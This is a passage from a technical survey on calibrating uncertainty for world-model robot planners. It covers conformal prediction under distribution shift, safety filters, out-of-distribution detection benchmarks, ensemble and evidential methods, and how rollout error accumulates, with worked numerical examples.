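If the 99 calibration trajectories are safe and familiar, the threshold limits false alarms, so the planner will wrongly refuse about 10% of new trajectories like them. The threshold doesn't limit how many unsafe trajectories the planner accepts, because no unsafe trajectories were used to calculate it. If U(g) were a random number unrelated to g, the false-alarm rate would still be 10%, but the threshold would catch only 10% of unsafe goals. The threshold may catch none if the unsafe goals are recorded collapses that the model predicts with unusually low uncertainty.

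To limit missed detections, the engineer has to calibrate on unsafe examples instead. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a classifier that gives safe latent states high scores. The paper sets the classifier's threshold using only held-out violations, so that at most a chosen share of similar violations can pass as safe. The limit doesn't apply to dangers unlike those violations.

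The score can also be the model's error, such as the difference between the predicted and actual lean of the tower. If the 90th smallest error is 3 degrees, the predicted lean plus or minus 3 degrees contains the true lean 90% of the time, a share called the coverage. The planner can check the whole interval against a stated limit, as in the safe-exploration proofs.

But coverage is an average over situations. If 5% of the calibration pulls are on bottom blocks, the interval could be wrong for all of them and still cover 90% of pulls overall. An engineer would prefer 90% coverage for each input, but *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that no method can guarantee this for arbitrary data with continuous inputs unless its intervals are infinitely long on average.

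An infinite threshold lets every goal through when it is used as an alarm level for U(g). But when it is used as an error bar around a prediction, the range includes every outcome, so the planner can't accept any goal as safe.

### Why planning breaks exchangeability

The threshold is calibrated on trajectories that the planner did not choose. Suppose these were random pulls, and the planner now imagines 50 random pulls and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. Each of the 50 has a 10% chance of an error larger than the threshold, so if the errors are independent, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one has such an error. Because the planner favours pulls that an error makes look good, errors on the pulls it chooses can exceed the threshold much more than 10% of the time.

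Recalibrating on the planner's own trajectories helps only until the planner changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, since the next one produces different trajectories. The new threshold can itself change the policy. Other people and vehicles can add to the problem by reacting to the planner. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) models this as a loop in which the threshold changes the controller, the controller changes how the others move, and their new movements require a new threshold.

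One repair is to add a margin to the threshold at each policy update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) sets the margin to β times the largest difference between the old and new policies, where β is an upper limit on how much the score can rise per unit of policy change. If the threshold is 3 degrees, β is 10 and the largest difference is 0.1, the margin is 1 degree and the new threshold is 4 degrees. The engineer has to know β, and a planner that learns quickly needs wide margins.

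### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber and colleagues calculate how much coverage is lost when exchangeability fails for any reason. Let Z be the sequence of calibration points followed by the new point, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new point and the i-th calibration point swapped. Then

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where each wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the engineer fixes in advance. The distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

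If the points are independent, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the i-th point and the new one. With 99 equally weighted calibration points and every dᵢ at 0.05, coverage falls by at most 9.7 percentage points, from 90% to no less than 80.3%. If the planner goes somewhere the calibration data doesn't cover, every dᵢ is 1 and coverage is no longer guaranteed.

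A second version of the bound compares only the distributions of errors, which can make the estimated loss of coverage much smaller. If the world model ignores colour, blocks of a new colour don't change the distribution of errors, so coverage doesn't fall, although the blocks might be unfamiliar according to a density score computed from the images.

The weights help when conditions drift gradually, because the engineer can make old data count for less. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while Barber and colleagues kept coverage close to 90% with weights. When a planner considers a new kind of goal, the engineer has no recent data on it to favour. Nobody can measure dᵢ for goals that nobody has tried, so the engineer can't calculate the bound on lost coverage.

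### Weights that make the interval infinite

Tibshirani and colleagues restore full coverage for one kind of shift. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. The repair uses the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how common x is in use divided by how common it was in the calibration data. Each calibration score counts in proportion to its own ratio. The new input's score is unknown, so the method places it at infinity, with a share of the total weight equal to

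w(x) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − α. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the threshold rises if difficult inputs have become more common and falls if easy ones have.

Suppose the 99 calibration points each have a weight of 1 and α is 10%. For a new input with a weight of 1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error, as before. At a weight of 5 it is the 94th smallest, and at 10 it is the largest error in the set. At 11, the new input has 11/110 of the total weight, which is exactly 10%. Above 11, the 99 finite errors together have less than 90% of the weight, so no finite threshold is enough and the interval is infinite.

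A planner that used the width of this interval as U(g) would have a calibrated measure that does become infinite. As a goal becomes stranger, the measure jumps from the largest recorded error to infinity rather than growing towards it. The point where it jumps depends on α and the amount of data. With 9,999 calibration points of weight 1, the goal's weight has to exceed 1,111 before the jump happens.

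The jump also depends only on familiarity, so the interval stays finite for a recorded type of collapse that is no more common in use than in the calibration data. If the engineer weights an alarm threshold on U(g) in the same way, the threshold becomes infinite for the least familiar goals. The alarm then cannot go off for those goals, although the safety argument depends on it there.

The weighting also requires knowing w(x), which Tibshirani and colleagues estimate by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from inputs in use. If the classifier gives x a probability p of coming from use, the estimated ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90% and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one.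 Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, and weighting by the estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%.

Estimation was easy here because there were only five input variables and the shifted test points came from the same collection of measurements as the calibration points. For an unfamiliar goal, the classifier has to extrapolate, and Hein and colleagues' result on ReLU classifiers suggests that it may be almost certain of either answer. If it answers "in use", the ratio goes to infinity and the planner refuses the goal. But if it answers "calibration", the ratio goes to zero and the interval is no wider than for a practised pull. The infinite interval therefore depends on another learned model classifying unfamiliar inputs correctly.

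In practice, engineers may remove infinite weights. One classifier that Tibshirani and colleagues tried gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases. This produced infinite weights that caused numerical problems, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weights at 99.

The coverage theorem also requires every region the planner might visit to have some chance of appearing in the calibration data, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states. An engineer who knew which regions had no chance of appearing could assign them infinite intervals, which always contain the true value. The covariate shift assumption can also fail. If someone swaps in heavier blocks that look the same, each image is as likely as before and every ratio stays at 1, but the model's predictions are wrong.

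Even a correct ratio can loosen the guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small region becomes about 21 times more common and the rest hardly changes. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, so 99 trajectories would count as fewer than five.

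Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to any data distribution, including one that an agent changes by its own choices. They call the most general case "exceedingly impractical to compute" and derive workable versions for particular kinds of distribution shift. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that practical use has been held back because the necessary quantities are hard to evaluate, especially in high-dimensional spaces. A planner that works from camera images operates in such a space.

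### Correcting the threshold after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), needs neither exchangeability nor a likelihood ratio. It adjusts the working error rate αₜ after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and λ here is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, and each success narrows it slightly. Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

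(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ),

whatever the data. With α = 10% and λ = 0.05, this is 19/T. After 1,000 predictions, at most 11.9% can have been misses. After 100, the limit is 29%, and for the first 19 there is effectively no limit. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

This method can also produce an infinite interval. With the same settings, three misses in a row lower αₜ from 0.1 to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. A negative error rate makes the interval infinite, and it stays that way for eight steps. By then the planner has acted on three wrong predictions, and the tower may have fallen on the first. The guarantee suits a planner that can tolerate occasional errors, such as one that forecasts demand for electricity, much better than one whose first error may be irreversible.

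### Applications in robot planning

Three robot planners from 2026 rely on these methods. Each addresses a different weakness of the basic threshold and keeps some form of the exchangeability assumption.

Marques and Berenson (2026) address the averaging problem in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* with a method called OCULAR. They tested it on a simulated robot that crosses a plane with slippery patches, where it travels 30% further than its model predicts. A neural network compresses the robot's view of the ground ahead into six numbers. A decision tree then sorts combinations of view, velocity and action into groups with similar prediction errors, and each group gets its own conformal threshold. The robot can therefore learn from other maps that fast movement on ice is unpredictable, without any calibration data from the map it has to cross.

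With a target of 90%, the results on four maps were:

| | No calibration | One threshold for everything | OCULAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data from the tested map | None | Yes | No |
| Coverage on normal ground | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| Coverage on slippery ground | 6% | 62–72% | 91–94% |
| Runs that reached every goal without a collision | 0–33% | 0% | 100% |

The single threshold was too wide on normal ground and too narrow on ice. It failed in every run, mostly because it was too wide. Nearly every plan the robot considered seemed to risk a collision, so the collision penalty no longer distinguished good plans from bad ones, and the robot headed straight for its goal. An infinite interval on every option would have the same effect on any planner that has to choose one.

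Marques and Berenson assume that the calibration and test transitions are exchangeable, so the robot must already have crossed some ice. The slippery ground is new to the dynamics model, but the calibration data include it. They measured coverage on a regular grid of positions, speeds and actions, like the one that supplied the calibration data, so the coverage figures don't test what happens when the planner chooses the actions. The planner did choose them in the 30 runs per map, and the robot passed every run. But the guarantee covers only one step ahead. A run took roughly 180 to 280 steps, so at a 10% error rate, about 18 to 28 predictions could miss. Marques and Berenson make no theoretical claim about longer plans, because the views the planner predicts for later steps may not be exchangeable with real ones.

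Nath and colleagues do bound the error over several steps. Their planner works in the latent space of a world model trained on camera images. To keep the total error rate over T steps below δ, they allow δ/T at each step. For δ = 10% and ten steps, that is 1% per step, and a finite threshold then requires at least 99 calibration examples. They used tens of thousands. The planner carries the error bounds along the plan, producing a widening tube of possible latent states, and accepts a plan only if its whole tube passes the calibrated classifier.

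In 35 simulated runs per task, a planner with error bounds kept a cube held by a robot arm below a height limit in 94% of runs, and moved a rope around an obstacle with two arms without touching it in 100%. Without the bounds, the planner was safe in only 25–31% of the cube runs and 69–78% of the rope runs. In a third task, both versions were always safe, so it provides no evidence on whether the bounds help. The gains on the other two tasks are large, but 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%.

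The theorem assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors, which came from expert demonstrations. To support this assumption, Nath and colleagues keep the planner inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states. This keeps it out of regions with little or no calibration data, but inside the ellipsoid it can still favour states where the model's predictions are too optimistic. The guarantee also covers only a planning horizon of five to ten steps, not a whole run.

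Cao and Bansal measure the world model's errors as they happen instead of predicting where it will fail. At each step, their filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one computed from the current camera images. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius around the next prediction. The filter searches within that radius for the least safe state and replaces the robot's action if that state is too dangerous. The radius would start at infinity because there are no past errors yet, but Cao and Bansal cap it at a value calibrated on whole trajectories. Without the cap, the search could reach latent states that don't correspond to any physical state, and the filter would become far too cautious.

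The researchers tested the idea on a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and travels 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. Ensemble disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed, but the measured prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, early enough for the filter to steer away from the obstacle. In 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, the filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter when the researchers fed the world model out-of-date images. These runs replayed recorded actions, so they don't show how a planner would respond to the filter over time.

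A filter like this can react only after the model has made an error. It helps when a slippery zone comes before the obstacle, but not when the first wrong prediction is the collapse itself, and it can't compare distant goals in advance. The theorem about the radius also gives a loose bound. With the settings for the real arm, there is a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of a run's T steps, which is 62% in a run of 100. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee. Even the theorem assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration ones, and they note that the filter can break this assumption by intervening if the calibration data contain no recovery movements.

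## Benchmarks of uncertainty under distribution shift

Conformal prediction guarantees a threshold's error rate only on data like the calibration set. On other data, the error rate depends on how the planner's uncertainty measure behaves. Researchers have tested this behavior most thoroughly in image classifiers, because they can blur a photograph by a chosen amount or replace it with one of an object the classifier never learned. These tests measure whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, but not whether unsafe goals are unfamiliar.

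### Calibration error on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, a set of larger ones in a thousand classes. They then applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each to make 80 corrupted versions of each test set, in which every image still has a correct label.

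Each method was scored by its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The calculation groups predictions by confidence and weights each group's gap by its share of the predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

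The error grew with the intensity of the corruption, whatever the method. Across the 80 versions, its quartiles in percentage points were:

| | Single network | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 5.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
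| ImageNet, lower quartile | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant fitted to held-out data, worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images but much less well on badly corrupted ones. On advertising data with some features replaced at random, it gave worse probabilities than no adjustment. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) also warn that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

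Deep ensembles clearly outperformed other methods at the time, especially under the worst corruption. Doubling the width of a single network didn't produce a similar gain, so the ensembles' extra parameters don't explain their advantage. Five members gave most of the benefit. In a test on newsgroup posts, only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on posts from topics outside the training set.

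The best method, the ensemble, could still be badly overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included sixty unfamiliar classes. Even the ensemble's predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

### What an AUROC of 0.95 leaves out

Calibration error can't be computed for a photograph of an object that belongs to none of the classifier's classes, because there is no right answer. For such inputs, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

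Suppose four familiar pulls on a Jenga tower have uncertainties of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four unfamiliar ones have 4, 5, 7 and 9. If each familiar pull is paired with each unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar pull has the higher uncertainty in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. But a planner that refuses only pulls with uncertainty above 6, to avoid false alarms, allows two of the four unfamiliar pulls.

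The same thing happens at higher scores. If uncertainty has a bell-shaped distribution of the same width for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, an AUROC of 0.95 means the two averages are about 2.3 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs then misses 25% of unfamiliar ones, and a threshold that flags 1% misses half. To miss only one in a thousand unfamiliar inputs, the planner would have to refuse 78% of familiar ones. Achieving that miss rate while refusing only 1% of familiar inputs would require an AUROC of about 0.9999.

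For some other distributions, no reasonable threshold removes the misses. Suppose 95% of unfamiliar inputs have higher uncertainty than every familiar input, and the other 5% have lower uncertainty than all of them. The AUROC is again 0.95. Any threshold that accepts even one familiar input also accepts that 5%, and penalising uncertainty would steer the planner towards those inputs.

Even a perfect benchmark score can't establish a safety guarantee. If a detector caught all of 10,000 unfamiliar images, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 0.03% of images drawn in the same way. But a guarantee has to cover every unsafe goal the planner might consider, including kinds that nobody thought to collect. Benchmarks are much better suited to comparing methods on specified shifts, where they show large differences between them.

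### Epistemic estimates that track noise

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the usual estimates separate lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) from randomness (aleatoric uncertainty). They reimplemented 19 methods and ran them on 13 tasks with ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions. The standard formula divides the entropy of that spread into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, which is the mutual information.

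The two parts tended to rise and fall together, with a rank correlation (1 if both put the images in the same order) of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. A penalty on such an "epistemic" estimate would therefore also penalise randomness.

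*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) suggests that the formula itself is a cause, because it rules out some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values when aleatoric uncertainty is low. In the earlier example of five classifiers that are each certain about a tower, epistemic uncertainty can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67. Any value in between requires at least one unsure classifier, which also raises aleatoric uncertainty.

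The results for detecting unfamiliar images depended heavily on the details of the test. The unfamiliar images were ImageNet photographs corrupted at the second of five intensity levels. A method based on Mahalanobis distance came first, but it was the only method trained on those corruptions at that intensity, and its advantage vanished at the third level. DDU, the feature-density method that Gillis and Trappenberg place in the top tier, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

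The same benchmark contains one of the better results for uncertainty estimates. On ImageNet, nearly all the methods stayed about as good at telling a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, even as corruption of the images pushed its accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10, this ability declined along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues think ImageNet's wider range of images may explain the difference. The methods also ranked very differently on the two datasets for nine of the 13 tasks, so success on small images is weak evidence that a method will work on large ones, and even weaker evidence that it will work in a robot.

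### Detection scores in 2026

The most recent large comparison is by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, which introduces a software package of the same name and uses it to test 23 methods. Near OOD images resemble the training classes, and far ones don't. For ImageNet, the near sets contain objects outside the thousand classes, many of them chosen because they are easy to confuse with a known class. The far sets contain wild plants and animals, and close-ups of textures. The AUROC for some of the methods was:

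| | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
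| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

Ensemble disagreement rises on unfamiliar images, and on average it ranks them better than a single network's uncertainty does. The gain is about four percentage points on far ImageNet images, under two on far CIFAR-10 images and less than one on near ImageNet images. If the distributions were bell-shaped, the ensemble's score of 0.820 would mean missing about 64% of the far images at a 5% false alarm rate, and the best score in the table, 0.952, would mean missing 24%.

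The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its lead comes entirely from how it measures their disagreement. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. Its uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those ranges. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that a single probability distribution can't express ignorance and that models should output sets of distributions like these. The wrapper's scores partly support this view, but two other methods that output such sets scored below the single network on ImageNet.

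Hofman and colleagues also varied the uncertainty formula while keeping the trained models fixed. They replaced mutual information with a version that counts disagreement only when members' most likely classes differ. On near images, this lowered the CIFAR-10 ensemble's score from 0.901 to 0.799 and that of SNGP, the approximate Gaussian process method, from 0.847 to 0.563. Members often agree on the most likely class for images none of them has seen. A planner that checked only whether its models rank the same action highest would probably lose information in the same way.

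Ensembles also take longer to train. On ImageNet, a single model took about 3 hours and an ensemble about 25. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods using the same amount of computation, since much of the ensembles' apparent advantage comes with that extra training.

### Evidential networks

Evidential methods try to get epistemic uncertainty from one network in a single pass. Instead of one probability per class, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of the K classes. These amounts define a distribution over possible class probabilities, and the epistemic uncertainty is

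K / (K + e₁ + … + e_K).

With ten classes, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when there are 90 units of evidence. A posterior network sets the evidence for a class to the number of training examples in that class times their density near the input's features. An input far from all the training data should therefore get almost no evidence and the high uncertainty, close to 1, that a cautious planner needs.

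On ImageNet, though, the posterior network did barely better than guessing. A successor, the natural posterior network, did much worse than guessing on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.256 on near images and 0.220 on far ones. This means that in about three out of four pairs, it gave the familiar image higher uncertainty than the unfamiliar one. Its ordinary predictions were also unusually poor, so faulty training may explain part of the result. But an older and simpler method, evidential deep learning, also scored below a plain network on all four tests.

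One likely reason is that a training label gives the right class but not the right amount of evidence. Manchingal and colleagues cite findings that many evidential training objectives don't make epistemic uncertainty shrink as data accumulate, and that some methods need unfamiliar examples during training. Evidential methods performed best in one of Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, which involved predicting a classifier's own mistakes on familiar ImageNet images. But the evidential classifiers were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy.

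### Disagreement in larger models

Ensembles have a different weakness. Their members may agree more as each one gets bigger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, notes that predictions averaged over twelve independently trained networks have only a twelfth of the variance of a single network's predictions. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between the averages. As the groups grew, the disagreement on unfamiliar images shrank towards zero and detection of those images slowly got worse.

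Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. Consistent with this, members of ensembles trained on handwritten digits disagreed less when the networks were wider, even about pictures of clothing. Kirsch also extracted ten differing sub-networks from one wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement, though this doesn't prove that the averaging caused the loss.

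In the digits experiment, the AUROC improved slightly with width. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they all shrink by the same factor, but a planner's penalty shrinks with them. Suppose the safe goal has an uncertainty of 0.02 and the unsafe goals have 0.20. With a highest possible value of 10 and a safe value of 6, as in the earlier examples, λ must exceed about 22 to ensure that the planner picks the safe goal. If a larger model divides both uncertainties by ten, the AUROC is the same, but λ must exceed 222 and a refusal threshold of 0.1 no longer rejects any of the unsafe goals. An engineer who upgrades the model therefore has to set λ or the threshold again.

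Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that ensembles can be less uncertain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. They trained ensembles of ten small fully connected networks, varying the networks' width and the number of training images. A large network with little data should be the most uncertain, because many settings of its weights fit the data, but on CIFAR-10 its uncertainty was unusually low. This is the "hole" of the title. When they used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell below 0.5 both there and for small networks with a lot of data. In those regions, an uncertainty penalty would push a planner towards unfamiliar inputs.

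Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data, and there was no reversal on the handwritten digits. Fully connected networks are also an unusual choice for photographs. But an ensemble of standard convolutional networks also behaved oddly: its uncertainty on familiar images rose as the training set grew towards a thousand images. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats a fall in uncertainty with more data as a basic requirement for any epistemic measure.

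*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) partly confirms these reports. It proves that if training eventually determines the prediction, ensemble disagreement goes to zero regardless of the number of members, while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. If training leaves the prediction partly undetermined, the disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the exact Bayesian variance, where α is the scale of the starting weights and τ is the spread of the prior. If α is a tenth of τ, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of the Bayesian value. Practical ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases.

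*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports the same problem in networks that make predictions about linked items. Ensemble members trained from different starting points made very similar predictions, including under a distribution shift that increased their errors.

In language models, ensemble disagreement seems to fall gradually as the models get larger. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, made 72 comparisons between public models and trained small models of their own. Disagreement about the next piece of text fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by about 17–37%.

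They also divide the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid into a visible part, which averaging the members removes, and an invisible part, which includes the errors all members share. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the visible part by 31% and the invisible part by 42%. If the visible part had been 20% of this loss before the increase, it would be 23% afterwards, so disagreement would be a slightly better guide to the remaining error even though the members disagreed less. The safety proofs need a bound on the model's error, and that bound would still have to include the invisible part.

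They also found that models disagreed more on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs, than on ordinary web text, and disagreed less if they had shared part of their training before separating. Hofman and colleagues started all the members of their ImageNet ensemble from the same pretrained weights, so fully separate training might have scored better than 0.820, though it would have taken much more compute.

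### Regression beyond the training range

World models mostly predict numbers, so tests on regression are more relevant to planners than tests on photographs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to give intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. The paper tested them on data like the training data, then on a soft shift that still overlapped with it, and finally on a hard shift. Hard shifts included concrete older than any specimen in the training data and jet engines with a new kind of fault.

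On familiar data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values in every dataset. Under the hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. None of them was reliably better than the others, so the ensembles did not keep the lead they had on corrupted photographs.

The methods failed in different ways. Intervals from decision trees stopped changing beyond the training range. Gaussian processes could reach full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the target's whole range. Ensembles correctly gave larger uncertainties to larger errors, but all their uncertainties were too small, much as linear extrapolation predicts. Uncertainties that are too small are a problem mainly for a planner that uses the interval as an error bar on a safety limit.

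The twelfth method was a form of weighted conformal prediction, which can return an infinite interval. It did so for 98% of points in the five datasets where the hard shift went beyond the training range, and Lawal and colleagues regard this refusal to predict as a legitimate safety response. Knowing the exact likelihood ratios didn't reduce the refusals, because the calibration set had too few relevant points. For the few old-concrete points where the method returned a finite interval, the interval contained the true value only 67% of the time.

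Improvements from tuning on familiar data predicted improvements under the soft shift, but their correlation with improvements under the hard shift was only 0.04. Changing the Gaussian process's kernel moved hard-shift coverage by as much as 47 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. For an engineer choosing a kernel, results on young concrete are almost no evidence of which one will do best on old concrete.

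## Experiments on uncertainty in world models

Unlike the engineering models that Lawal and colleagues tested, a world model starts each prediction from the last, so errors can build up over a rollout. A planner needs U(g) to reflect the error of the whole rollout, but ensemble disagreement measures only the model's uncertainty about a single step. How well this disagreement predicts rollout error seems to depend on whether the model predicts physical quantities or a latent state computed from images.

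### Models of physical states

The most favourable evidence comes from models whose state is a short list of positions, angles and speeds. In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) used cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They collected data by moving the cart at random, deleted every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side, and trained an ensemble on the rest. The ensemble's predictions varied more at the deleted angles.

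Their planner subtracts a penalty for this disagreement from the predicted reward of each action sequence. Disagreement tends to rise with every step into the future, even in a good plan. To keep the last few steps from dominating the penalty, the planner divides the variance at each step by the average variance at the same depth in earlier rollouts. Averaged over three runs, the penalty reduced both the time spent at the deleted angles and the reward. Radic Webster and Flach treated missing data as danger, but the deleted angles were only unfamiliar, not dangerous. The experiment supports the claim that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar states, but doesn't test whether unsafe states are unfamiliar.

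Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, state their safety limits explicitly. A simulated drone, for example, must not tilt by more than 10 degrees. Their filter, UPSi, checks each action that a learning agent proposes. It searches for a short action sequence that begins as close as possible to the proposal, keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in a region where a controller can keep the system safe from then on. The ensemble also has to be certain about every step. For a single state variable, the certainty score is

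a/(a + e),

where a is the aleatoric variance and e is the epistemic variance, estimated from the disagreement. The score is 1 if the members agree perfectly and approaches 0 as they diverge. At the threshold of 0.9 that UPSi uses for the drone, e can be at most a ninth of a, so the filter tolerates more disagreement where the system is noisier.

UPSi surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain every state the real system could reach. The proof assumes that wherever the models in the ensemble agree, their average prediction is unbiased and their estimate of the noise is at least as large as the real noise. In a test on cart-pole with a thoroughly trained ensemble, the ellipsoids contained the states reached in 100,000 simulated runs.

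For the main experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the filter, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantee. They trained agents eight times each on a pendulum, cart-pole and the drone. Agents with UPSi broke the limits less often than agents with XMPSC and earned about as much reward. XMPSC is an earlier filter that uses the same kind of ensemble but doesn't require certainty. The improvement was larger on cart-pole and the drone than on the pendulum. Frauenknecht and colleagues think this is because a model with more dimensions has more errors for the search to exploit.

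To achieve the extra safety, UPSi changed between 81% and 100% of the drone's actions in evaluation, depending on the run, though many of the changes may have been small. Finding each drone action took at least 10 seconds, which is far too slow for a real flight.

### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a model's one-step error is never more than ε, and one step of the model multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L. At each step of a rollout, the existing error grows by a factor of at most L and the model adds a new error of at most ε. After k steps the error is therefore at most

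ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to distinguish three cases for the error in latent states. The error stays bounded if L is below 1, grows at most linearly with the number of steps if L is 1, and can grow geometrically if L is above 1. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1.

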